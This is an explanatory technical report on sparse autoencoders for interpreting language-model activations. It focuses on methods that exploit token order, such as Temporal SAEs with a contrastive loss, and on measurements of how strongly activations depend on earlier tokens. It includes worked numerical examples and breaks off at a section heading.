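# Sparse autoencoders that use token order in language-model activations

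## What does a standard sparse autoencoder do, and what does it ignore?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to interpret a larger one. It takes the list of numbers that a language model holds internally while processing a word, and rewrites that list as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for something a person can recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code. A standard SAE processes each word's list separately, without using the lists for the words around it. Since late 2025, several research groups have built SAEs that use word order. Most of their experiments use two small open models, Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2-2B.

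### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer produces one vector, called an activation, for each token. A 500-token passage therefore gives 500 activations at each layer, each with 768 entries in Pythia-160M or 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. The model can use earlier tokens when it computes an activation, so the activation at the word "bank" can reflect whether the passage is about rivers or loans.

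The individual entries of an activation are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. An SAE is meant to recover those directions.

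### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $x_t$ be the activation at token position $t$, with $d$ entries. The encoder turns it into a code $f_t$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is much larger than $d$:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_t + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and, in newer designs, most of the small positive values too. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

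$$\hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,f_t + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and each entry of $f_t$ is the strength of that feature at token $t$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$ is thus a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants to make this loss small:

$$\ell(x_t) = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f_t \rVert_1$$

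The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes the use of many features by adding up the feature strengths, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the penalty. Shu and colleagues point out that without this penalty, an SAE could reproduce its inputs without separating out anything meaningful in them. Raising $\lambda$ makes the SAE use fewer features but reconstruct its inputs less accurately.

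A small example shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. Activations have two entries, and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The constants are zero and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths 3.1 and 3.9, reconstruct the activation (3.1, 3.9) exactly. The error is zero and the penalty is 0.1 × 7.0, so the loss is 0.70. The direction (0.6, 0.8) alone, at strength 4.98, gives (2.99, 3.98). Its squared error is about 0.02 and its penalty about 0.50, so the one-feature code has a lower loss, 0.52, even though its reconstruction is slightly wrong.

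Real dictionaries are far larger. The comparisons in later sections mostly use 16,384 features, of which about 20 are active at a token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 were active at a token.

### BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs

Two standard designs are the baselines for nearly every method in this field. Both change how the SAE allocates its features, but neither uses token order.

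The older TopK design drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest strengths at each token, so every token gets the same number of features, however much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead applies the limit to the whole batch, meaning the set of tokens that the SAE processes in one training step. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest strengths, regardless of which tokens they belong to. With 4,096 tokens and $k$ = 20, it keeps 81,920 strengths. Some tokens ended up with a single active feature and others with more than 80. The marker that opens every text, which carries almost no information, was among the tokens with the fewest. On GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK's reconstructions were better than TopK's at the same average number of active features per token. After training, a fixed threshold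 replaces the selection across the batch, so a token's code no longer depends on which other tokens share its batch.

Matryoshka SAEs address a different fault. When a dictionary grows, the pressure towards short codes favours narrow features over general ones. A feature for punctuation may split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Or a general feature may develop holes, which researchers call absorption: a feature for words that start with E stays silent on "Elephant", because a dedicated elephant feature already covers that word. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained nested dictionaries together. With sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the loss is

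$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(m_i)} \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}^{(m_i)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ features only. (A small extra term, which revives unused features, is left out here.) The earliest features must describe the activation passably without help from the rest, and this pushes them towards general content. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 features active per token, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 for BatchTopK to 0.05. The price was a small loss of accuracy, 70% of the variance explained against 72%, and about 50% more training time with five nested levels.

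Later comparisons mostly use a two-level Matryoshka SAE with 20% of the features in the inner dictionary. It is a useful control because it divides features into general and specific ones without using token order. If a method that uses token order finds more general features than the Matryoshka SAE, that division alone cannot explain the gain.

### Reconstruction, probes, descriptions and steering

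The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures reconstruction:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over the dataset. An SAE that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) instead report the fraction unexplained, $1 - \text{FVE}$, in *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs. FVE doesn't measure whether the missing part matters to the language model. To test that, researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction and check how much worse the model predicts the next token.

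A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as the topic of a passage, from codes or activations. If it succeeds, its input contains information about the label. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the most widely used set of SAE tests, restricts the probe to the $k$ features whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples. High accuracy at $k$ = 1 means that one feature roughly matches the concept. A dense probe uses all the features, so its accuracy is little evidence about any one of them.

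The autointerpretability score measures how well a written description of a feature predicts where the feature activates. One language model reads passages where the feature is active and writes a short description of it. A judge model then sees new passages, only some of which activate the feature, and uses the description to guess which ones do. The score is the share of correct guesses. A feature that activates on full stops is easy to describe and predict, so a high score doesn't show that a feature is abstract.

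Small differences on these tests may be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same Gemma-2-2B SAE five times with different random seeds. From the spread, he calculated that two single scores must differ by at least 0.016 in autointerpretability, or 0.035 in one-feature probe accuracy, for the difference to be reliable. Using a larger suite of 113 probing datasets lowers the probe threshold to 0.004. These thresholds cover only scoring noise, and training the same design again adds more noise.

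Steering is an intervention in which a researcher changes a feature's strength while the model runs, passes the altered activation to the later layers, and observes the output. When Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet, its behaviour changed in ways that fitted their interpretation of the features. Unlike a probe, steering can therefore show that a feature affects what the model does.

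### Token order drops out

Over a text of $T$ tokens, the training objective of a standard SAE is an average of separate losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(x_t)$$

The training loss is a sum over tokens, so it does not depend on their order. For any reordering $\pi$, $\sum_t \ell(x_{\pi(t)}) = \sum_t \ell(x_t)$, and the same dictionary minimises both. In the toy case, the direction (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs a second activation, (3, 4), exactly, with a loss of 0.50. The total loss for the two tokens is 1.02 in either order. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) start from this sum to argue that SAEs assume independence over time (see the next section).

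BatchTopK does not treat tokens entirely independently during training, because all the tokens in a batch share one budget of active latents. But it ignores position when allocating that budget, so it treats neighbouring tokens the same way as tokens from different documents.

The sum also doesn't penalize abrupt changes in the code from one token to the next. Suppose the SAE has the same three toy directions but can use only the one that best matches the activation. For the activation (4.0, 2.1), it uses (0.6, 0.8), which has a match of 4.08, compared with 4.00 for (1, 0). If the next token's activation is (4.0, 1.9), the match for (0.6, 0.8) drops to 3.92, so the SAE uses (1, 0) instead. The two codes have no feature in common, even though the activations are almost the same.

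Developers shuffle activations on purpose before training. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled them in buckets of about a million. They guessed that shuffling more thoroughly would help little, but did not test this systematically. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses a shuffled buffer of a million tokens and gives training stability as the reason. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which trains a close relative of the SAE on the model Qwen3-8B-Base, takes at most 512 tokens from each sequence and draws its batches at random from a pool of 163,840, so that every batch contains tokens from many texts.

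The shuffle happens after the language model has read the text in order, so each activation keeps whatever information it holds about its context, and an SAE can in principle find a feature for the topic of a passage. But the shuffle removes the record of which activations were neighbours, so the SAE can't use their adjacency as evidence that they have something in common.

### The complaint about single-word features

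Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, complain that the features of standard SAEs are often local and noisy. Their examples include features for "The" at the start of sentences and for sentence endings, rather than for the subject matter a reader would want to see. They think it more plausible that the method is biased towards shallow patterns than that language models hold no deeper content. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, similarly argue that encoding tokens one at a time favours token-specific features and obscures topic, style or task state.

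A few examples cannot establish how common such features are. Standard SAEs also find other kinds of features. Templeton and colleagues found ones for sarcasm and for discussions of brain science, though in a much larger model and with far larger dictionaries. The complaint is better read as being about what share of the features are of this kind and how steadily features stay active across a text, rather than about what a standard SAE can find at all.

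The blogger nostalgebraist had raised the underlying objection in 2024. The activations of a passage form a table with one row per token, and the rows are related. For example, English prose does not turn into the middle of a long Chinese passage at the next token. An SAE compresses each row separately, so a feature that is true of a whole passage incurs the sparsity penalty again at every token. This could tilt the dictionary towards local features. It could also make a passage-level feature flicker, turning on only at tokens where it reduces reconstruction error enough to outweigh the penalty. As a remedy, nostalgebraist sketched an SAE that uses earlier tokens as context and encodes only what is new.

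This argument was based on intuition, without an experiment or a worked-out design. A topic feature adds to the sparsity penalty at every token, but it also reduces the reconstruction error. Training discourages it only where its contribution is too small to offset the penalty, or where stronger word-specific features fill the limit on active features. That may well be common, but it does not follow just from the feature repeating across tokens.

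### "Temporal" and the idea of slowness

Methods that use the relation between rows are often called "temporal". In this report, the word refers to the order of tokens in a text, but it has other meanings elsewhere, so titles can be misleading. In *Time-Aware Feature Selection*, Li and Ren (2025) propose "Adaptive Temporal Masking", where time means the progress of the SAE's own training. The method tracks each feature's importance with running averages over training batches and is more likely to switch off the less important features. It does not use token order, although Bhalla and colleagues list the work among those that use a temporal signal. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) use time to mean the sequence of checkpoints, the saved states of a language model during its training. In *TIDE* (2025) and *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting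 Diffusion Models* (2026), time means the steps in which an image generator turns noise into a picture.

Several of the token-order methods assume that whatever changes slowly is likely to be higher-level content, an idea much older than language models. When an object moves across the field of view, the signal at each point of the retina changes quickly, while the identity of the object stays the same. In *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, Földiák (1991) trained a network on sequences of shifting patterns so that it learned to respond the same way wherever the pattern lay. Wiskott (1998), in *Learning Invariance Manifolds*, gave an algorithm that extracts slowly varying features from a sequence of vectors. Luo and colleagues trace their motivation to Földiák and to the slow feature analysis that Wiskott and Sejnowski published in 2002. Klindt and colleagues, in *Towards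 Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020), made a related assumption called sparse transitions, in which most of the underlying factors barely change from one moment to the next and a few change a lot. In vision, these assumptions rest on the persistence of physical objects. Text offers no such guarantee, and its features change at very different rates, since a topic can last for pages while the part of speech changes at almost every word.

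## How strongly do activations depend on earlier tokens?

A standard SAE ignores token order during training, and how much it misses depends on how much the activations in a text have in common. Lubana and colleagues measured this for whole activations in Gemma-2-2B and Meta's larger open model, Llama-3.1-8B. Luo and colleagues measured it for single features in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Both groups used text from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code.

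The measurements bear on Lubana and colleagues' claim that the SAE training objective treats codes at different positions as independent and identically distributed. Codes are independent if the code at one token carries no information about the code at another, and identically distributed if their statistics are the same at early and late tokens. Activations could violate either condition without violating the other.

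### Early and late positions differ

A sequence is stationary if its statistics stay the same from beginning to end. To test this, Lubana and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position, roughly the number of directions over which they spread. They took the activation at position $t$ from each of $M$ texts, scaled it to length 1, and computed

$$d_{\text{eff}}(t) = \left[\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(x_{t,i}^{\top}x_{t,j}\right)^2\right]^{-1}$$

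where $x_{t,i}$ is the activation at position $t$ in text $i$. If the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, the result is about $k$. If 90% of their squared length lies along one direction and 10% along another, it is about 1.2.

In both models, the dimension rose steadily with position. It stayed nearly constant in the control, a "stationary surrogate" made by shuffling the positions within each text. This is expected, because after shuffling, every position holds a random draw from the whole text.

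Lubana and colleagues conclude that activations become denser, so that later ones need more concepts to explain them. The measurement doesn't establish this, because it compares different texts at the same position. If every text had exactly one topic, drawn evenly from 100 topics with perpendicular directions, the dimension would be 100, but each activation would need only one feature. The dimension may rise simply because texts grow less alike as each develops its own subject.

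They also measured autocorrelation, here the cosine similarity between an activation and one from 5 to 20 tokens earlier, and found that it varied with position. For this test they built the surrogate differently, replacing the similarities at each lag with their average over all positions. The surrogate therefore keeps the average similarity between nearby activations and removes only the variation with position. The comparison is good evidence that activations are not stationary, but it does not measure how strongly an activation depends on its context.

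### Up to 80% of the variance

Lubana and colleagues measured this dependence more directly with a projection test. For each activation $x_t$, they found the weighted sum of the preceding $w$ tokens' activations that came closest to $x_t$. They then divided the variance of these approximations by the variance of the original activations. With 500 tokens of context, this ratio was as high as 80%.

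The weights are chosen separately for each activation $x_t$, using $x_t$ itself, so the test measures how much of $x_t$ can be expressed using earlier activations, rather than how much could be predicted before seeing the token.

Even 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance on average (500/2,304), because Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 entries. Lubana and colleagues plot a random-direction baseline for this reason, along with one that uses the first token. A stricter control would use 500 activations from an unrelated document. If all texts favour some of the same directions, part of the 80% comes from those shared directions and not from the particular context.

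### Persistence along one feature's direction

A correlation between whole activations doesn't identify the features responsible. Luo and colleagues therefore trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs and followed the activations along each feature's direction. Let $d_j$ be the direction of feature $j$, scaled to length 1, and let $p_j^{(t)} = d_j^{\top}x_t$ be the extent of the activation along it. The persistence of the feature after $\tau$ tokens is

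$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_{t,j} > 0\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t)}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_{t,j} > 0\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p_j^{(t)}\right]}$$

where $f_{t,j}$ is the strength of feature $j$ at token $t$. Suppose the average projection is 2, rises to 10 where the feature is active, and stands at 4 sixteen tokens later. Then $R_j(16) = (4-2)/(10-2) = 0.25$, so a quarter of the rise remains. A value of 0 means that the projection has returned to its average.

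The measurements covered lags from 1 to 512 tokens and included only features that had been active at least 256 times. The control was text made by joining sentences from different documents so that no two adjacent sentences came from the same one. Each sentence is still coherent, but the text as a whole has no common subject.

Persistence fell with distance in both kinds of text, but much faster in the control. Luo and colleagues fitted power laws in which persistence falls in proportion to $\tau^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ about 0.32 for natural text and 0.87 to 0.92 for the control. On those curves, natural text at lag 64 retains about 26% of its lag-one persistence, and the control retains 2% to 3%. In natural documents, median persistence stayed clearly above zero even at a lag of 512 tokens.

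Much of the long-range persistence therefore depends on the continuity of the document. But $R_j(\tau)$ is computed from the later activation, not from its SAE code, so the projection can stay high even when feature $j$ is off, or because another feature with an overlapping direction has become active. The measure also doesn't distinguish persistence that arises because the language model carries information forward from an earlier token from persistence that arises because the text repeats the information, as when an article on football mentions football again.

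### Do earlier codes improve the reconstruction?

A second experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closer to the practical question of what an SAE would gain from access to earlier tokens. They left the trained SAE unchanged and added a correction from the code $\tau$ tokens back:

$$\hat{x}_t^{\text{ctx}} = \hat{x}_t + W_{\text{dec}}\left(w_\tau \odot f_{t-\tau}\right)$$

The vector $w_\tau$ holds one weight per feature, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A positive weight means that the feature's earlier activity predicts that the current reconstruction is missing some content along that feature's direction. The weights were fitted on 200 documents, separately for each lag. The correction was then tested on 100 other documents by measuring how much of the squared reconstruction error it removed.

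| Model | SAE | Error removed at lag 1 | Error removed at a longer lag | Mean weight at lag 1 | Positive weights at lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% (lag 32) | 0.068 | 76.2% |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% (lag 32) | 0.087 | 91.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) | 0.068 | 80.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) | 0.091 | 81.9% |

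When the weights were refitted with codes from the sentence-shuffled text, the correction very slightly increased the error. The gain therefore comes from the real context, but it is small.

The positive weights have at least two possible explanations. The SAE may be missing content that carries over from the previous token. Or a feature may still be present in the current activation but too weak to pass the selection threshold, and its activity one token earlier helps restore it. The second would fit nostalgebraist's worry about features that flicker on and off. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

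### Why 80% and under 1% are compatible

Lubana and colleagues' 80% is a share of the activation's variance, whereas Luo and colleagues' percentages are shares of the error that remains after an SAE has encoded the activation.

Each activation already reflects its context, so the SAE can represent that context without using activations from other positions. Earlier activations may contain the same information, but adding it again does not help.

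Luo and colleagues report an FVE of 0.94 for the BatchTopK SAE on Pythia-160M, which leaves about 6% of the variance unexplained. Removing 0.89% of that 6% recovers roughly 0.05% of the total variance. On Gemma-2-2B the FVE is 0.73, so removing 0.40% of the unexplained 27% recovers roughly 0.1% of the total.

The procedures also differ, since the projection test fits up to 500 new weights for every activation, while the context correction uses one fixed weight per feature for all documents. The correction also uses only one earlier token at a time, cannot use one feature's past activity to predict another feature, and leaves the dictionary unchanged. A more flexible correction might remove more error, and an SAE trained with access to context might learn different features. The small gain is evidence that per-token SAEs lose little reconstruction accuracy by ignoring earlier codes, but it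 does not show whether they divide the reconstructed part into useful features.

### The SAE objective as a prior

The argument that SAEs assume independence starts from a standard way of reading a loss function. Suppose someone wants the most probable codes given the activations, which statisticians call the maximum a posteriori estimate. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(f_{1:T} \mid x_{1:T}) \propto P(x_{1:T} \mid f_{1:T})\,P(f_{1:T})$$

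where $f_{1:T}$ stands for all the codes in a text of $T$ tokens, and $x_{1:T}$ for all the activations. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and maximising the probability becomes minimising that sum. If the reconstruction errors follow a bell curve, the term for $P(x_{1:T} \mid f_{1:T})$ is the squared error, up to constants. The remaining term, for $P(f_{1:T})$, corresponds to the sparsity penalty. This term is the prior: it expresses which codes count as plausible before anyone looks at the activations.

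The standard SAE adds up its penalty token by token. Undoing the logarithm turns that sum back into a product:

$$P(f_1,\dots,f_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T}\exp\left(-\lambda\lVert f_t\rVert_1\right)$$

The prior is a product of one factor per token, all of the same form, so the codes are independent and identically distributed across tokens. Lubana and colleagues extend the result to TopK and BatchTopK by rewriting these methods' limits on active features as penalties.

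If the codes at every token follow the same distribution, so does the number of active features. The prior therefore implies the same expected number at token 500 as at token 5, though the actual counts can differ, and under BatchTopK they vary from token to token.

For BatchTopK, even the independence is an approximation, because the derivation replaces the batch's shared limit on active features with a fixed penalty for each active feature.

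### Independent priors still allow correlated codes

The derivation correctly describes the penalty, but it doesn't show that a trained SAE produces independent codes, because the codes depend on the data as well as the prior.

Suppose someone estimates each day's temperature from that day's thermometer reading alone, using the same prior every day. The estimates for Monday and Tuesday will still be close, because the readings are close. But this method can't use Monday's reading to correct a doubtful one on Tuesday.

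An SAE's encoder computes $f_t$ from $x_t$ by a fixed formula, so identical activations always get identical codes. If a topic persists through a hundred consecutive activations, a topic feature can be active at all of them, and the penalty will be the same as if the hundred tokens had come from different documents. Lubana and colleagues leave the encoder's formula out of their proof on the grounds that it involves the data, while a prior concerns only the codes. This is valid for identifying the prior, but context reaches the codes through that formula.

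The proposition shows that the objective does not reward agreement between positions. This matters most when the evidence at a single token is ambiguous, as in the previous section's toy example, where a tiny change in the activation made the SAE swap one feature for another. Experiments are still needed to determine how much of the correlation in the activations remains in a trained SAE's codes, and whether a prior that links positions makes those codes more useful.

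The measured rise in dimension does not settle the corollary either. It shows that activations from different texts spread over more directions at later positions, but the corollary is about the number of features in a single activation. A more direct test would count how many features an SAE needs at each position to reach the same reconstruction error.

### Tight budgets and feature switching

Lubana and colleagues add a geometric proposition to explain how a fixed limit on the number of active features could break up smooth structure. Suppose the activations lie on a smooth surface and can vary in $m$ independent directions near some point. If an SAE reconstructs them well using at most $K$ features at a time, with $K$ smaller than $m$, it must use different sets of features for at least two activations near that point.

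The proof is by contradiction. If the same $K$ features reconstructed every activation in the region, all the reconstructions would lie in a flat space of at most $K$ dimensions. The activations vary in more dimensions than that, so the reconstructions would miss some of the variation and the error would be high. For example, if an SAE has a budget of one feature, all the reconstructions that use the same feature lie on a line. If nearby activations vary in both the hue and the lightness of a colour, the SAE can't capture both without changing features.

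If reconstruction is perfect, the argument holds in every region around the point, however small. It is weaker if the error is merely low, because activations in a very small region hardly differ and one fixed set of features can represent them all with little error. The SAE has to switch features only once the region is large enough for the lost variation to exceed the allowed error. The proposition guarantees a switch in *some* region but doesn't require that region to be small. Real SAEs leave a good deal of variance unexplained, such as the 27% on Gemma-2-2B, so we can't infer from the proof how close together the switches are.

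The proposition also requires $K$ to be smaller than $m$. To apply it to an SAE with about 20 active features per token, researchers would need to show that activations vary in more than 20 directions *locally*. The rising dimension in the first experiment doesn't show this, because that measure can be high even when $m$ is low. For example, a curve that winds through 100 directions would score high on it, but the curve has only one direction of movement at each point, so $m$ would be 1.

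The proof assumes only a linear decoder and a limit on active features, and does not depend on token order. An SAE that rewarded agreement between neighbouring tokens but kept the same limit would face the same constraint. The proposition is therefore an argument against tight limits on active features, and only indirectly an argument for a temporal prior. It appears in the preprint of *Priors in Time*, but the theory sections of the version published at ICLR 2026 present the independence result without it.

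### Evidence from curved concepts

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on splitting. It shares several authors with *Priors in Time*, including Lubana. A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional arrangement of activations, such as the loop that the days of the week form in Llama-3.1-8B.

The study began with artificial data whose structure was known. The researchers placed 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space, built each data point by adding points from a few of them, and trained TopK SAEs with different budgets. With a very small budget, the SAEs split each shape among unrelated groups of features, as the budget argument would suggest. Near a budget of four, a compact group of features covered each shape. With larger budgets, the shapes fragmented again across many redundant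 features, which the researchers call dilution. In these experiments, raising the budget therefore reduced splitting only up to a point.

The study then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B with budgets of 64, 128 and 256 features, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of the designs reliably represented a concept with a compact group of features. Reconstructing a concept took many more features than the concept had dimensions, and single features covered only part of its range. For the concept of years, most of the SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, and others that tracked the decade.

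These results support the observation that SAEs fragment smooth structure, but they cast doubt on the idea that a shortage of features fully explains it. A loop of weekdays has far fewer than 64 dimensions. A shortage could still play some part, because each activation combines many concepts that compete for a limited number of features.

In the manifold study, Bhalla and colleagues also qualify the claim by Lubana and colleagues that SAEs lose the local geometry. They point out that an SAE with accurate reconstructions must preserve the geometry somewhere in its code. The geometry is spread over a group of features, so it is hard to see in any one of them. They recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without using labels, by analysing which features tend to be active together.

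These results are about the values of a concept, such as Tuesday or 1987, not successive tokens in a passage. The study did not test whether codes break up in the same way along a text, or whether a temporal prior reduces the damage.

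## How does rewarding agreement between adjacent tokens work?

The Temporal SAE (T-SAE) of Bhalla and colleagues is a two-level Matryoshka SAE with an extra term in its training loss that rewards a chosen group of features for similar activity at adjacent tokens. The encoder is the standard one and takes one activation at a time, so neighbouring tokens influence which directions the SAE learns but not how it encodes a token after training.

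### Stable and changing variables

Bhalla and colleagues start from a simple model of how a speaker produces text. Each token $\tau_t$ depends on the tokens so far, on high-level variables $h_t$ such as the subject and the speaker's intent, and on low-level variables $l_t$ such as a word's grammatical gender:

$$\tau_t = \phi(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_{t-1}, h_t, l_t)$$

In their example, "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", the topic is plant biology throughout, but only "plants" is a plural noun. They take this division partly from a 2004 model by Griffiths and colleagues, which combined long-range topics with short-range grammar.

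A language model then reads the text. Bhalla and colleagues suppose that its activation encodes both kinds of variable through an invertible function $g$, so that $x_t = g(h_t, l_t)$ and the activation determines the variables. They add two assumptions:

- **Temporal consistency:** any two tokens from the same sequence have similar high-level variables, $h_t \approx h_{t'}$.
- **Hierarchy:** the high-level variables alone reproduce the activation to within some error, $\lVert g(h_t, 0) - x_t \rVert \le \epsilon$, and the low-level variables supply the rest.

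### Where the assumptions are doubtful

The assumption of temporal consistency fails when a text changes topic, but this does limited damage because the training loss applies the assumption only to adjacent tokens. In a 500-token text with one change of topic, only one of the 499 adjacent pairs spans the change.

Trained T-SAE features can follow such changes. Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one sequence, and plotted the eight most active features of their Gemma-2-2B T-SAE. The active features changed clearly where one text met the next, but some stayed active in a later, unrelated text. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the language model retains the earlier context. The T-SAE's design supports this explanation because its encoder has no access to earlier tokens, so a feature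 that stays active must be responding to something in the current activation.

Even within a single topic, concepts may not stay active from one token to the next. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that the conceptual features of a per-token SAE commonly activate at scattered positions across a text, instead of varying smoothly. This would count against temporal consistency only if the concepts themselves come and go in the activations. The scatter may instead be an artefact of the per-token SAE, which can drop a feature when stronger ones fill its limit on active features.

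Persistence is also an imperfect sign of meaning. A text's formatting and language can last as long as its topic, while the person "she" refers to can change within a sentence. A feature that agrees across adjacent tokens may therefore be high-level in the model's sense without representing the text's subject matter.

The hierarchy assumption is weak as stated, because Bhalla and colleagues set no value for $\epsilon$, and any set of variables reproduces the activation to within *some* error. The assumption matters mainly because it motivates how the T-SAE divides its features.

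### Two groups of features

Bhalla and colleagues trained the T-SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each T-SAE has about 16,000 features, with an average of 20 active per token under BatchTopK. They assigned 20% of the features, about 3,300, to the high-level group and the rest to the low-level group, the same split as in the Matryoshka baseline.

Let $z_t$ be the part of the code $f_t$ that belongs to the high-level group, and let $W_{\text{high}}$ hold the directions of those features. Training uses two reconstruction losses:

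$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{high}} = \lVert x_t - (W_{\text{high}}\,z_t + b_{\text{dec}}) \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = \lVert x_t - (W_{\text{dec}}\,f_t + b_{\text{dec}}) \rVert_2^2$$

As in other Matryoshka SAEs, the high-level group must reconstruct the activation alone, and the low-level group learns to fill in what is missing. The loss does not require low-level features to change quickly, but Bhalla and colleagues expect them to because the high-level group already captures the slowly changing content.

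The reconstruction losses alone would not produce that result. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{high}}$ falls whenever the high-level group captures more of the activation, including details of the current word. The extra term discourages the group from capturing those details, so it must be what pushes the group towards stable content.

### The contrastive loss

The extra term requires pairs of adjacent activations, so Bhalla and colleagues load each activation $x_t$ with the previous one, $x_{t-1}$, and then shuffle the pairs. Each batch therefore contains $N$ intact pairs from many different texts.

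Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level code of the current token in pair $i$ and that of the previous token in pair $j$. The similarities form a table with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. True neighbours lie on the diagonal, and every other entry compares tokens from different pairs, which serve as "negatives". Each row works like a multiple-choice question: given the current token, which of the $N$ previous tokens came just before it? The columns pose the same question in reverse. For pair $i$, the right answer gets the probability $p_i$ in its row and $q_i$ in its column:

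$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ki}}}$$

The contrastive loss is low when both probabilities are high, and it is symmetric because it counts both directions equally:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(\log p_i + \log q_i\right)$$

The full loss for a batch is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{high}}^{(i)} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}^{(i)}\right) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$$

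with $\alpha = 1$ in all the T-SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained.

Cosine similarity compares the proportions of two codes and ignores their overall size. If two high-level features have strengths 2 and 1 at one token and 4 and 2 at the next, the similarity is still 1. The loss thus rewards the same mixture of features at both tokens, even if the mixture becomes stronger or weaker.

### A batch of two

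Suppose a batch has two pairs, one from a cookery text and one from a legal text. True neighbours have similarity 0.9, and tokens from different texts have similarity 0.1. For the cookery row, the probability of the right answer is

$$\frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9}+e^{0.1}} = \frac{2.460}{2.460+1.105} = 0.690$$

and its negative logarithm is 0.371. The other row and both columns give the same value, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$ = 0.371 + 0.371 = 0.742.

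If the SAE gave every token the same high-level code, all four similarities would be 1, including those between cookery and legal tokens. Each probability would then be one half, and each row would add log 2 = 0.693 to the loss. The total loss would be 1.386, almost twice as much as before, even though agreement between neighbours had risen from 0.9 to 1.

The negatives prevent what Bhalla and colleagues call smoothness collapse. A reward for agreement alone would be highest for a code that was the same for every token. With negatives, agreement between neighbours lowers the loss only if it exceeds the agreement between unrelated tokens.

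The reconstruction loss would also prevent a completely constant code, because such a code could reproduce only one fixed activation. It protects less against partial collapse, in which a few high-level features are active in every text and make all the codes look alike. The negatives discourage both kinds of collapse.

### Large batches and the missing temperature

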